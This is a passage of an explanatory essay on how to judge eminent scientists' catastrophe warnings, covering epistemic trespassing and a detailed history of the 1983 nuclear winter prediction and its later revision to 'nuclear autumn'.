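# Catastrophe warnings by eminent scientists: nuclear winter, recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and AI

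## How to judge a scientist's warning about an unseen catastrophe

Several times in the past half-century, prominent scientists have warned the public of a possible catastrophe that nobody had yet seen. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to halt some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In the same year two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four co-authors warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from fires started by nuclear weapons would severely cool the Earth's surface. Since 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's artificial intelligence (AI), has warned that AI could escape human control.

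The science behind these warnings differed widely, but their listeners faced much the same problem. No one could point to an earlier instance of the disaster. The case rested on calculation, analogy or extrapolation, which most listeners could not check, so they had to rely heavily on the speaker, whose expertise was often at least partly in another field.

### Epistemic trespassing

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Nathan Ballantyne, 2018) defines epistemic trespassers as thinkers who are competent to judge well in one field but pass judgment in another where they lack that competence. It treats a field as a set of questions. An expert in the field, whatever their degrees or titles, has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.

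Ballantyne's leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims, concluded that they were wrong, and dismissed him as a crackpot. He accused the researchers of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets helped fund his side of the dispute.

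The episode is more complicated than the usual account. In *Ascorbic Acid and the Common Cold*, Pauling wrote that he was puzzled by the conflict between popular belief in the vitamin and official opinion, and that he then went through the published reports of controlled trials. Hemilä (1997) reviewed the same question in *Vitamin C Supplementation and the Common Cold* and found that Pauling was right that vitamin C has some effect on colds, but too optimistic about its size. Pauling had taken his numbers from a single placebo-controlled trial of schoolchildren at a skiing camp in the Swiss Alps, who are a poor sample of the general population, and Hemilä called the extrapolation "too bold". But Hemilä also judged that the prevailing consensus, that vitamin C does nothing for people except prevent scurvy, was mistaken.

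Two trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit from oral vitamin C for cancer, but they did not quite test Pauling's treatment. His collaborator Ewan Cameron typically began with about two weeks of 10 grams a day given intravenously, according to a comment in Science News. Pauling, the standard cautionary tale, was therefore right about the direction of vitamin C's effect on colds but wrong about its size. The direction and size of a predicted catastrophe should also be judged separately.

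### Why an outsider's confidence is suspect

Ballantyne's argument applies even when trespassers are right. If an expert believes an answer and knows that another field has relevant evidence or skills she lacks, she has reason to think she formed her belief unreliably. This isn't direct evidence about whether the answer is true, but it gives her a reason to lower her confidence unless she has a defence.

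Ballantyne considers three defences a scientist might give for judging a question outside her field. She might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as an astronomer can fairly say of astrology. But outsiders are quick to call a field worthless and are badly placed to know whether it is. She might say that her own evidence settles the question, but then she has to explain why the specialists are still arguing. Most often, Ballantyne expects, she will say that her skills carry over, so that someone who reasons well about physics can reason well about other things.

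For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether skills carry over to new problems, with discouraging results. In a 1908 experiment, repeated by others in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted better when the experimenters changed the depth. The new task was close to the old one, and skills often fail to carry over when tasks differ more. Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. People also apply skills where they don't fit. When experimenters asked middle-school students for the age of a ship's captain with 26 sheep and 10 goats aboard, about three quarters gave a number, though the question can't be answered. In *Trespassing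 Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, a plain-language summary, Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) conclude that the further experts move from their own field, the less likely their skills are to carry over.

Most of these experiments gave puzzles to children or students, whose situation is quite unlike that of a senior scientist who has spent two years on a new problem. The closest evidence Ballantyne cites on professionals is a 1991 study in which the psychologist Samuel Wineburg gave historians and high-school students conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still did much better than the students. Competence therefore seems to decline gradually outside a person's specialism.

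Ballantyne also worries that trespassers seldom notice they are trespassing. He draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject also tend to misjudge how little they know, because recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as giving one.

Outsiders need not keep quiet. Ballantyne objects to confident opinions in another field, but not to investigating its questions. He suggests learning the other field properly, or working with someone from it who can test the answer. He also allows conditional claims, such as "if their field shows this, then mine shows that". A climate modeller is within her field when she calculates how far a given quantity of smoke would cool the ground, but outside it if she adds that a war would produce that much smoke.

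### Replies to Ballantyne

One reply is that experts' fields overlap in practice, so an expert who speaks about another field is not necessarily trespassing. A haematologist in charge of a patient may reject an oncologist's plan for a bone marrow transplant because the patient could not get enough nourishment to survive it. The haematologist knows less about cancer than the oncologist, but enough about this patient and about medicine in general to overrule the advice responsibly. This authority extends only as far as the overlap. A hospital's lawyer can speak to the legal definition of brain death, but has no standing on the settings of a ventilator. On this view, the useful question about a warner is how much of their own field bears on the exact claim.

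In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) wants an explanation of the wrong that covers trespassers who do not acknowledge their trespassing, and one in which their expertise matters. Ballantyne's argument begins with a reflective expert who sees the gap in her knowledge, so it applies less well to Pauling, who apparently saw none. DiPaolo argues that trespassing abuses the authority that experts enjoy and neglects the vulnerability of novices, who cannot tell where the expertise stops. If he is right, a guess that is harmless in a seminar, where colleagues will challenge it, may be an abuse on television. A speaker partly corrects this by telling the audience which parts of the claim lie outside her field.

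The economics writer Noah Smith (2021), in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, is more hostile. He asks who gets to decide where the fences run. In practice, he says, communities of experts certify one another, and some of them hold territory they have not earned. He calls this epistemic squatting, and offers string theory in physics and one school of American macroeconomics as examples. He also thinks Ballantyne ignores the good that outsiders do:

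- They bring novel ideas. Smith quotes business researchers who asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group was better at thinking of novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own.
- They compete. When Nate Silver moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting, the established forecasters had to improve.
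- They are freer to break a consensus. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic Zeynep Tufekci, a writer from outside epidemiology, argued for masks against official guidance, and the health authorities later came round.

Smith picked these cases because they turned out well, and he grants that the pandemic also produced many cranks. Without a count of both, we can't tell from his list how often an outsider is worth listening to. The roofers and skaters came up with more novel ideas, but not necessarily more correct ones. Still, his point carries weight when a danger may have gone unnoticed, because an outsider may be well placed to raise the possibility, even if not to judge how likely it is.

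Levy and Varley take a position in between in *Mind the guardrails*. They think that trespassers can appeal to relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. This means taking the opinions and the shape of the debate in the other field very seriously. Readers can check this in the historical record, which usually shows whom a warner consulted and how the warner answered specialists who disagreed.

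### Why a catastrophe belongs to no single field

Ballantyne calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from two or more fields. His example is the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. Questions about future catastrophes are at least as hybridized. No one is trained in all the subjects needed to judge the claim that a nuclear war would cause a famine. That requires knowing which targets the weapons would hit, how much of a burning city would turn to smoke, how high the smoke would rise, how much the ground below it would cool, and what the cold would do to harvests and the food trade.

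Suppose an estimate is the product of four quantities, each from a different field and each uncertain by a factor of three either way. If all four errors point in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about ninefold. Even if a specialist then determines one of the quantities exactly, the typical error is still nearly sevenfold.

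So anyone who assesses a whole catastrophe is partly an outsider, including people who say there is nothing to fear. A meteorologist who dismisses the predicted famine is making claims about cities, smoke and crops too. Ballantyne himself suspects that "we must trespass to answer most important questions". Calling a warner an outsider is therefore of little use unless the critic says which link in the chain is outside the warner's expertise, and who knows that link better.

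### Three moves that look like one

Critics often complain that a famous scientist who issues a warning has "gone beyond the science". The phrase can refer to three different actions, each with its own risks.

A scientist who moves from one science to another, as Pauling did from chemistry to medicine, is trespassing in Ballantyne's sense. The remedy is more evidence, more skill or better collaborators.

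A scientist may also move from a finding to a policy, which depends on costs and on what people value as well as on facts. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that someone who can reliably assess claims about the evolution of viruses will typically lack the competence to say whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. Scientists disagree about whether they should make this move. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 climate scientists in the United States and Britain. Some feared that advocacy would bias science or make it look biased, and thought that scientists who advocated on topics outside their expertise were misusing their authority. Others saw sounding the alarm as a duty of experts and citizens. The researchers found that both concerns can arise in the same case, as when a scientist speaks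 up to correct a misuse of the evidence and risks being accused of bias for doing so.

The third move is from a team's result to one famous spokesperson. A team's members may together cover most of the fields a question needs, and Ballantyne recommends this kind of collaboration. Then a television producer invites one member, usually the best known. That person defends colleagues' calculations in a few minutes, without the error bars, and may go on to questions the team never studied. A fair judge considers the whole team's expertise when rating the paper, but only the speaker's when rating the interview.

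### Two traps in keeping score

A warning can be reasonable on the evidence of its day and still prove wrong, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether it was well founded. Only the warning's basis was within the scientist's control. Ballantyne counts Isaac Newton as an expert in the physics of his time, although many of Newton's views were mistaken, because Newton had the evidence then available and the skill to weigh it. Conversely, a trespasser, someone who judges matters outside their expertise, may be right by luck.

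Warnings expressed as probabilities are even harder to score. Suppose a scientist puts the chance of a disaster at 10 per cent, a critic puts it at 0.1 per cent, and the disaster does not happen. The scientist gave that outcome a probability of 90 per cent and the critic 99.9 per cent, so the evidence favours the critic only slightly, by a ratio of 1.11 to 1.

The other trap is that a warning people heed may never be tested. If governments ban a substance and the harm fails to appear, the ban may have prevented it, or there may never have been anything to prevent. Those who gave the warning and their critics can both cite the absence of harm as evidence that they were right. Scientists can sometimes resolve the question by measuring the mechanism on which the warning depended, or by observing what happens where the ban does not apply. Where they can do neither, nobody knows whether the warning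 was right.

### Four questions for every case

Because a simple tally misleads, it helps to put the same four questions to each warning.

1. How far did the speaker stand from the field? The answer may differ for each link in the chain, and for the team and its spokesperson.
2. What exactly did the speaker claim, and with what stated uncertainty? "Could" and "would" are different claims, and a scientist may write one in a journal and say the other in a newspaper.
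3. What policy followed, and would it have come anyway? The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the warning is its counterfactual effect. A treaty signed after a warning may owe it nothing, so evidence from the people who made the decision counts for more than the order of events.
4. How did the estimate change afterwards, and what became of the speaker's standing? A reputation can fall while the estimate holds up, or survive an estimate that collapses. It also has two audiences. The scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed worried above all about losing the trust of their peers. With the public, according to earlier studies that the same authors review, climate scientists can generally argue for a policy without losing credibility, though calling for new nuclear power plants may be an exception.

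## The 1983 nuclear winter warning

The idea that a nuclear war could chill the Earth began with research on Mars. In late 1971 the American spacecraft Mariner 9 began orbiting Mars during a dust storm that covered the whole planet. Its instruments showed that the dusty air was warmer than usual and the ground beneath it colder, because the dust was absorbing sunlight. Over the following months the dust settled and temperatures returned to normal. Carl Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon then calculated similar effects on the Earth, using volcanic eruptions as a test. Sagan reported in his magazine article *Nuclear Winter* (1983) that the cooling they calculated for major eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements.

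In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the atmosphere with dust. Sagan's group calculated that such an impact could have darkened and cooled the planet. In 1981 the group began to ask whether nuclear explosions could do the same (Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*).

Researchers were still thinking mainly about dust. They came to consider smoke by accident, through a study of ozone. The Swedish journal *Ambio* was planning a 1982 issue on nuclear war and asked Paul Crutzen, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in West Germany, to cover the atmosphere. Crutzen had done pioneering work on how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and nuclear fireballs make nitrogen oxides. But when he and John Birks of the University of Colorado ran their model, they found no significant loss of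 ozone. Martin (1988) explains in *Nuclear winter* that the superpowers had been replacing their largest bombs with more numerous smaller ones, which send less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather. While working on the problem, the two chemists happened to think about the fires that nuclear explosions would start.

Their paper, *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon*, described smoke from burning cities, forests, farmland and oil and gas fields. They estimated that it would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least a factor of two and possibly by more than a hundred, probably for weeks. They thought that many survivors of the war would starve. They did not say how cold it would get, as Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) point out in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*

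Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan took that step in *Nuclear Winter*, a 1983 paper in Science that soon became known as TTAPS, after its authors' initials. Turco coined the term "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

### Who the authors were

Sagan had a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics. Pollack's doctorate was in astronomy and Toon's in physics, and both had been Sagan's students. Ackerman had trained in atmospheric science. Pollack, Toon and Ackerman worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Turco, whose doctorate was in electrical engineering and physics, worked for a Los Angeles research company and had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years.

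All five were qualified to assess how a layer of fine particles affects sunlight and the temperature beneath it. Sagan had studied that question for Mars and had edited Icarus, the leading journal of planetary science, for 12 years. But none had trained in how cities burn, how military planners choose targets or how crops respond to cold.

Sagan also did less of the work than the public supposed. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites David Grinspoon, who knew all the authors and had Pollack as a postdoctoral adviser, as saying that Sagan knew the research intimately but was not a major scientific contributor. The group needed his public standing. The director of Ames, afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, dropped his objections to the work only after Pollack telephoned Sagan and Sagan intervened.

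### From targets to cold

The prediction depends on a chain of eight steps. The figures below come from the TTAPS baseline case, a war of 5,000 megatons (one megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT).

1. Each side picks its targets. TTAPS assumed 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the total yield falling on urban or industrial areas. Bombs that burst on the ground, as at missile silos, throw up dust. Bombs that burst in the air over cities start fires.
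2. The heat sets light to whatever will burn. TTAPS assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of inner city would burn, consuming 10 grams of material on every square centimetre, along with 230,000 square kilometres of suburb at 1.5 grams.
3. The fires spread or die, depending on weather, terrain and rubble. Some may become firestorms, in which winds rush in from all sides and feed a central column of rising air. TTAPS assumed that 5 per cent of the urban fires would do so.
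4. A small part of the burned material becomes smoke. TTAPS put that share at 1.1 per cent in inner cities and 3.6 per cent in suburbs. Black, sooty smoke matters most, because soot absorbs sunlight while ordinary dust mainly scatters it.
5. The smoke rises. In the lower atmosphere rain washes it out. In the stratosphere fine particles typically stay up for about a year. TTAPS let firestorm plumes climb as high as 19 kilometres.
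6. Winds carry the smoke around the hemisphere, within one to two weeks by the TTAPS estimate.
7. The smoke absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms and the ground darkens.
8. The land cools, because it continues to lose infrared heat, much of which passes out through the smoke. The oceans store so much heat that they cool by a few degrees at most.

Researchers calculate the quantity of smoke by multiplying the area burned, the material consumed per unit of area and the share of that material that becomes smoke. They measure it in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The baseline total in the most famous nuclear winter calculation was 225 Tg. More than half of this, about 124 Tg, came from suburbs, and only 13 Tg came from inner cities. Forest and grass fires supplied most of the rest. The suburban figure depended heavily on the share of burned material that became smoke. At the inner-city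 rate of 1.1 per cent, the suburbs would have produced 38 Tg.

### Why the quantity of smoke matters so much

The effect of smoke on light is easy to work out roughly. Optical depth is a number for how strongly a layer blocks light. To find it, multiply the mass of smoke by the area of light each gram absorbs, then divide by the area over which the smoke spreads:

optical depth = (mass × absorption per gram) ÷ area

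The share of direct sunlight that gets through the smoke is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus the optical depth. Suppose each gram of smoke absorbs the light falling on 5 square metres, and the smoke covers the Northern Hemisphere (2.55 × 10^14 square metres) evenly. Then 150 Tg of smoke (1.5 × 10^14 grams) has an optical depth of 2.94, and about 5 per cent of the direct sunlight reaches the ground.

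| Smoke (Tg) | Optical depth | Direct sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 91% |
| 22.5 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 14% |
| 150 | 2.94 | 5% |
| 225 | 4.41 | 1% |

Direct sunlight falls exponentially as smoke increases, so modest disagreements about smoke become large disagreements about light. If 150 Tg is three times too high, 38 per cent of direct sunlight would get through instead of 5 per cent. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reported that some weapons-effects experts and the Defense Nuclear Agency thought TTAPS had overestimated the smoke tenfold. A tenth of the baseline smoke would let through 64 per cent of direct sunlight instead of 1 per cent. An error in the smoke's absorption per gram would have the same effect as an error in its mass.

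The table leaves out scattered light, some of which also reaches the ground, so the ground would be less dark than these figures suggest. But the table still shows that the result was most sensitive to the quantity of smoke. This was the weak point, because that quantity came from the earlier steps of the chain, where the authors had to borrow estimates or guess. They were most expert in the last two steps, which turn smoke into darkness and cold.

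### The one-dimensional model

TTAPS calculated how the loss of sunlight would change temperatures using a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air where conditions vary with height but not from place to place. It used sunlight averaged over the year and assumed that the whole cloud appeared at once, spread evenly over the hemisphere.

A single-column model has no winds to carry warm sea air over the land. The authors noted that the oceans would moderate the cold, but as Martin observes, most readers looked at the tables and the abstract, which emphasised the extreme temperatures over land. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, his essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan cited preliminary estimates that atmospheric circulation might reduce the cooling by some 30 per cent, for example from 40 degrees to 30. He left this correction out of the rest of the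 essay to provide "a small margin of safety". Such a margin is reasonable in designing a bridge but biases a scientific estimate, although Sagan did disclose it to his readers.

Assuming an even cloud also exaggerated the darkness. If the same 150 Tg of smoke covered only half the hemisphere, almost no direct sunlight would get through in that half and all of it would in the other, so the average would be about 50 per cent instead of 5. Real smoke would start in hundreds of separate plumes and would probably go up over days or weeks, since a war need not happen all at once.

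Other simplifications may have made the result too mild. TTAPS assumed that rain would remove particles throughout the lower atmosphere, although the upper part of that layer may be very dry. And when smoke warms the air above cold ground, the air stops mixing, much as in the stratosphere, so the smoke could stay up longer than TTAPS calculated. Sagan mentioned both effects but left them out too. In 1983 nobody knew the combined effect of all these errors. Sagan called for a three-dimensional calculation, and the models that other groups later built mostly gave milder cooling.

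### The two wars people remembered

In the 5,000-megaton baseline, the average inland temperature in the Northern Hemisphere fell to −23 °C after three weeks and took about three months to rise back above freezing. Sagan rounded this to −25 °C in his magazine article. The TTAPS abstract, covering many possible wars of several thousand megatons, gave −15 to −25 °C. These figures are the temperatures reached, but later accounts sometimes present them as the size of the drop. Smithsonian magazine, for example, describes a drop of 15 to 25 degrees in the global average.

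The second, more surprising case was a war of only 100 megatons, less than 1 per cent of the world's arsenals, with every bomb exploding over a city. The authors calculated optical depths above 2 for weeks and about two months of freezing temperatures on land, even in summer. Sagan told his magazine readers that the cold and dark would be almost as severe as in the 5,000-megaton war.

A war's megatonnage is a poor guide to how much smoke it would produce. In the calculation, the 100-megaton war did nearly as much damage to the climate as a baseline war fifty times larger, partly because it still had 1,000 explosions over cities, against roughly 2,000 in the baseline. The scientists also assumed that 3.3 per cent of what burned in the inner cities would rise as smoke, three times the baseline figure. Martin complains that people often misread the case as 100 bombs on 100 cities, and that any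 militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities. The calculation showed that a small fraction of the arsenals could do this much damage if the attackers concentrated on burning cities, but not that any 100-megaton war would. Sagan's phrase in the magazine, "even small nuclear wars", encouraged that mistake.

In the abstract, the authors called their results "necessarily imprecise" because so many wars were possible and the physical quantities were uncertain. They wrote mostly that effects "may" or "can" happen. They ran several dozen scenarios, some without fires. In one of these, 3,000 megatons fell on military targets, and the dust alone caused a temporary cooling of around 10 degrees, comparable to that of an ice age. Sagan wrote in Foreign Affairs that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications".

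In his magazine article, he also wrote that the team could conceivably have left out something important and that the effects would be more modest. But in the same passage he said that experience made further harmful effects likely, and elsewhere he stated without qualification that most of the human survivors would starve.

### The publicity

Sagan and his colleagues first took their findings to other scientists, almost a hundred of whom met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983 to review the work. Martin cites the climate modeller Michael MacCracken, who said that the draft used a 10,000-megaton war as its baseline and got the density of the smoke wrong by a factor of two. According to MacCracken, Sagan's group corrected the error after receiving comments, but also cut the baseline to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted consequences stayed the same. MacCracken's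 account shows how much the main result depended on the size of war assumed, though it doesn't show bad faith.

That same month, the organisers of a public conference planned for the autumn hired the public relations firm Porter Novelli. Its campaign eventually cost $100,000, according to Reason.

The public first heard the warning on Sunday 30 October, when Sagan's article appeared in Parade, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of about 30 million. The question on the cover was whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. A box headed "Something you can do" included a suggestion to write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and Parade offered to deliver the letters.

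The conference opened in Washington the next day, Halloween. Sagan began by saying he wished his message were only a ghost story, according to *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* in The Scientist. Soviet scientists took part from Moscow by satellite link. On 20 November about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war. In the discussion that ABC broadcast afterwards, Sagan described nuclear winter to an audience of tens of millions, according to Knoblauch (2014). He also toured college campuses.

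Science published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after Parade, and the Foreign Affairs essay came out that winter.

Reason called the order of events very unusual and more typical of stock-market manipulation than of honest inquiry. Powell, who is far less hostile, also writes that Sagan's team avoided the normal channels of scientific review. That criticism goes too far, given the April meeting and the paper's acceptance by a leading journal. A fairer complaint is that for almost two months, scientists not involved in the work or its review could read the conclusions in a Sunday supplement but not the published paper behind them. By the time they could examine the assumptions, nuclear winter was already a public cause with a famous advocate in Sagan.

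The campaign won attention but apparently did not make Americans think war was closer. Powell finds from opinion surveys that fear of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the Parade article appeared.

### The threshold and the case for deep cuts

In Foreign Affairs, Sagan turned to the policy implications of nuclear winter. He put the threshold for a climatic catastrophe at somewhere around 500 to 2,000 warheads, and wrote that a war below that level probably would not cause one. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads, those meant for each other's homelands. Sagan therefore called for a cut of more than 90 per cent, which would keep enough weapons to deter an attack but make a nuclear winter unlikely, even if accident or madness started a war.

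He also argued that nuclear winter undermined the case for striking first. Destroying the other side's land-based forces would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads. An attack that size might cross the threshold for nuclear winter even if the other side did not retaliate, and the smoke and dust would then drift back over the attacker within days. Countries not involved in the war could collapse too.

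The weak point of Sagan's warning was its danger threshold, which he put at about 100 Tg of smoke in the lower atmosphere. In the optical-depth formula, light falls smoothly as smoke increases, by about 2 per cent for each extra teragram. In the table above, 100 Tg lets through 14 per cent of direct sunlight. That is dark, but 80 Tg would let through 21 per cent, which is not very different. Any sharp threshold would have to come from how the atmosphere responds to the lost light, and later researchers discounted or qualified the idea.

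Estimating how many warheads would produce enough smoke added more uncertainty, because the number depends on where they land. Sagan thought a few hundred explosions over cities might be enough, but that it would take 2,000 to 3,000 large ground bursts at targets such as missile silos. By these figures, the smallest effective first strike was near the threshold, not well above it. He called his range for the threshold rough and said it would be prudent to base policy on a value below its low end. A 90 per cent cut would leave 1,800 strategic warheads, near the top of that range, and getting below 500 would take a cut of more than 97 per cent.

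Even someone who accepted every temperature in TTAPS could reject the policy, because the policy also depended on judgements about strategy and human behaviour that no climate model could settle. Reason drew nearly the opposite lesson. It argued that since burning cities make most of the smoke, the superpowers should aim at military sites instead, modernise their weapons, and build shelters and missile defences. Sagan had anticipated much of this. He agreed that small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding could avoid a nuclear winter, but thought they would tempt their owner to strike first. He also doubted that a missile defence could stop enough warheads to keep a war below the threshold for a nuclear winter.

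This part of the case was the furthest from Sagan's training, and he seems to have known it. He put his conclusion to people who knew the field and were likely to disagree with him. The long list of people he thanked for discussions or for reviewing an earlier draft included the former defence secretary Robert McNamara, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter and Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb and who became one of nuclear winter's leading critics.

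### Human extinction

The claim that nuclear winter might wipe out humanity came from a companion paper in the same issue of Science, not from the TTAPS calculations. In that paper, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, Sagan among them, wrote that "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded". In their abstract, the five TTAPS authors said only that long exposure to the cold, the dark and the fallout "could pose a serious threat" to human survivors and to other species. Smithsonian magazine joins the two sentences into a single quotation and credits it to TTAPS.

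Ehrlich and colleagues considered a more extreme war than the TTAPS baseline, with 10,000 megatons and unfavourable assumptions. They listed hazards including cold, darkness, radiation, ultraviolet light, failed harvests and social collapse, and warned that these might combine in ways nobody could foresee. Martin, who was not defending nuclear weapons, objected that they never explained how these hazards would kill everyone. The paper raises the possibility of extinction in its summary and conclusion but not in the discussion between them. Martin offered Tasmania as a counterexample, a Southern Hemisphere island with ample hydroelectric power and many sheep to feed its modest population through a failed harvest. Ehrlich and colleagues also applied the TTAPS land temperatures to the whole globe, although the model showed little cooling at sea.

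"Cannot be excluded" is a very weak claim, and strictly speaking Tasmania doesn't refute it. But in Parade, Sagan wrote that there seemed to be "a real possibility" of extinction, which sounds like a judgement that the chance is substantial. In Foreign Affairs he explained why even a modest chance mattered so much to him. If humanity lasted as long as a typical successful species, some 500 trillion people were yet to be born, so he considered extinction about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

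Sagan had opened that essay with a rule for judging such claims: "Apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence". He later wrote that when a matter is so grave and uncertain, it is wise to contemplate the worst, especially if its probability is not extremely small. The two principles are compatible, since a person can take precautions against a danger without believing that it is likely, but the first still requires someone to show that the probability is not extremely small. For severe cooling, Sagan could point to a known physical mechanism and to half a dozen calculations that he said confirmed the result, although the test against volcanoes had involved cooling of less than one degree. For extinction, he had the judgement of a group of biologists but no calculation.

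## How the nuclear winter estimate was revised, 1984 to 1991

Sagan had called for a three-dimensional calculation of nuclear winter, and climate modellers soon produced several. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov published one of the first in Moscow in 1983. Covey, Schneider and Thompson, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, followed in March 1984 with *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies from these years, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Many found less cooling than TTAPS, but most still found a significant effect on the global climate.

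### What the new models added

A three-dimensional climate model divides the atmosphere into layers of boxes, each a few hundred kilometres wide, and calculates the pressure, wind, temperature and moisture in each box. It can therefore include several things that TTAPS left out because it modelled a single column of air.

Winds carry heat from the oceans over the land, which reduces the cooling, especially near coasts. The same smoke cools the northern continents far less in January than in July, because in January they get little sunlight and are already cold. Rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere, but air warmed by the smoke rises and can carry it above the rain, a process called lofting.

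In their simulations, Covey and colleagues still held the smoke in place, keeping a layer over the northern mid-latitudes for one to three weeks. The layer had an absorption optical depth of 3, enough to absorb about 95 per cent of the light from an overhead sun. Temperatures in the continental interiors could fall well below freezing within days, whatever the season. The heated air also changed the winds in ways that suggested real smoke would spread well beyond where it started.

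In another paper titled *Nuclear winter*, Robert Malone and colleagues (1986) at Los Alamos, including Brian Toon of TTAPS, used a model in which smoke could travel, heat up and be removed by rain. Rain removed much of the smoke in the first two weeks. Solar heating lofted some of the rest and made the air below it more stable, so rain removed less of it. In July, with a lot of smoke, this heating could outweigh the effect of rain. In January, the sun was weaker and rain cleared the smoke faster. The model still produced significant cooling over the northern continents, but how much depended on the season and the quantity of smoke.

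The heating also carried smoke south. *Climatic response to large summertime injections of smoke into the atmosphere* describes a simulation with 150 Tg of summer smoke. The Hadley circulation, the large-scale overturning of air in the tropics, doubled in strength for about a week, then weakened to below normal as the smoke spread across the equator. Accounting for oceans and rain made the estimated cooling milder, while accounting for lofting made it last longer and reach further.

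### The official reviews

The United States Department of Defense had asked for a review in early 1983, months before the Parade article. The National Research Council published the review in 1985 as *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*. The review's committee of 18 included Turco and Toon from TTAPS and John Birks, who had first drawn attention to the smoke. It also included Jonathan Katz and Michael McElroy, two scientists whom critics of nuclear winter liked to quote.

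The committee assumed a war of 6,500 megatons, about half the world's arsenal, producing 180 Tg of smoke. It tried to choose a middling value for each quantity, but the ranges were wide. Based on the limited data, anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent of the material burned in cities might become smoke. There was little evidence on how much of that smoke would wash out as it rose, so the committee assumed half.

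In a chapter called *Atmospheric Effects and Interactions*, the committee estimated that daylight between 30 and 70 degrees north would stay below a tenth of normal for about two weeks. It also found that 180 Tg of smoke would absorb nearly all the sunlight, so the cooling would change little with more smoke, or with less, down to about 40 or 50 Tg. Below that, the cooling would shrink rapidly. Halving the smoke estimate would therefore barely alter the first few weeks, but cutting it tenfold, to 18 Tg, would remove most of the effect. This insensitivity to the amount of smoke came from simple models that had no gaps in the smoke, so it probably made the cooling look more robust than it was.

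The committee concluded that severe long-term effects on the climate could occur, but that its calculations gave only a general indication of how serious they might be. It would not vouch for any particular temperature. Some reviewers of the draft wanted the report to say only that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee refused, partly because people might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation.

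Knox (1984) wrote in *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study*, a memo to colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, that he was relieved the NAS report was as good as it was. But he thought that even this cautious report had played down the uncertainty about smoke from forest and city fires, which might exceed the uncertainty about how fast the smoke would wash out.

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, ran a larger review. Turco, Ackerman and Crutzen helped to write its volume on the atmosphere, *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* (Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, 1986), as did Michael MacCracken, the Livermore modeller who thought Sagan's results too severe. They expected that a large summer war could cool continental interiors by tens of degrees in the early weeks, but they did not endorse a sharp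 threshold. According to Martin, the key conclusion of the SCOPE reports was that more people might die in countries outside the war, most of them from starvation, than in the countries fighting it.

### "Nuclear autumn"

In the summer of 1986, two of the modellers from Colorado published *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) in Foreign Affairs, where Sagan had argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. They wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions of the original hypothesis now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". They thought "nuclear autumn" was a better name for the likely effects.

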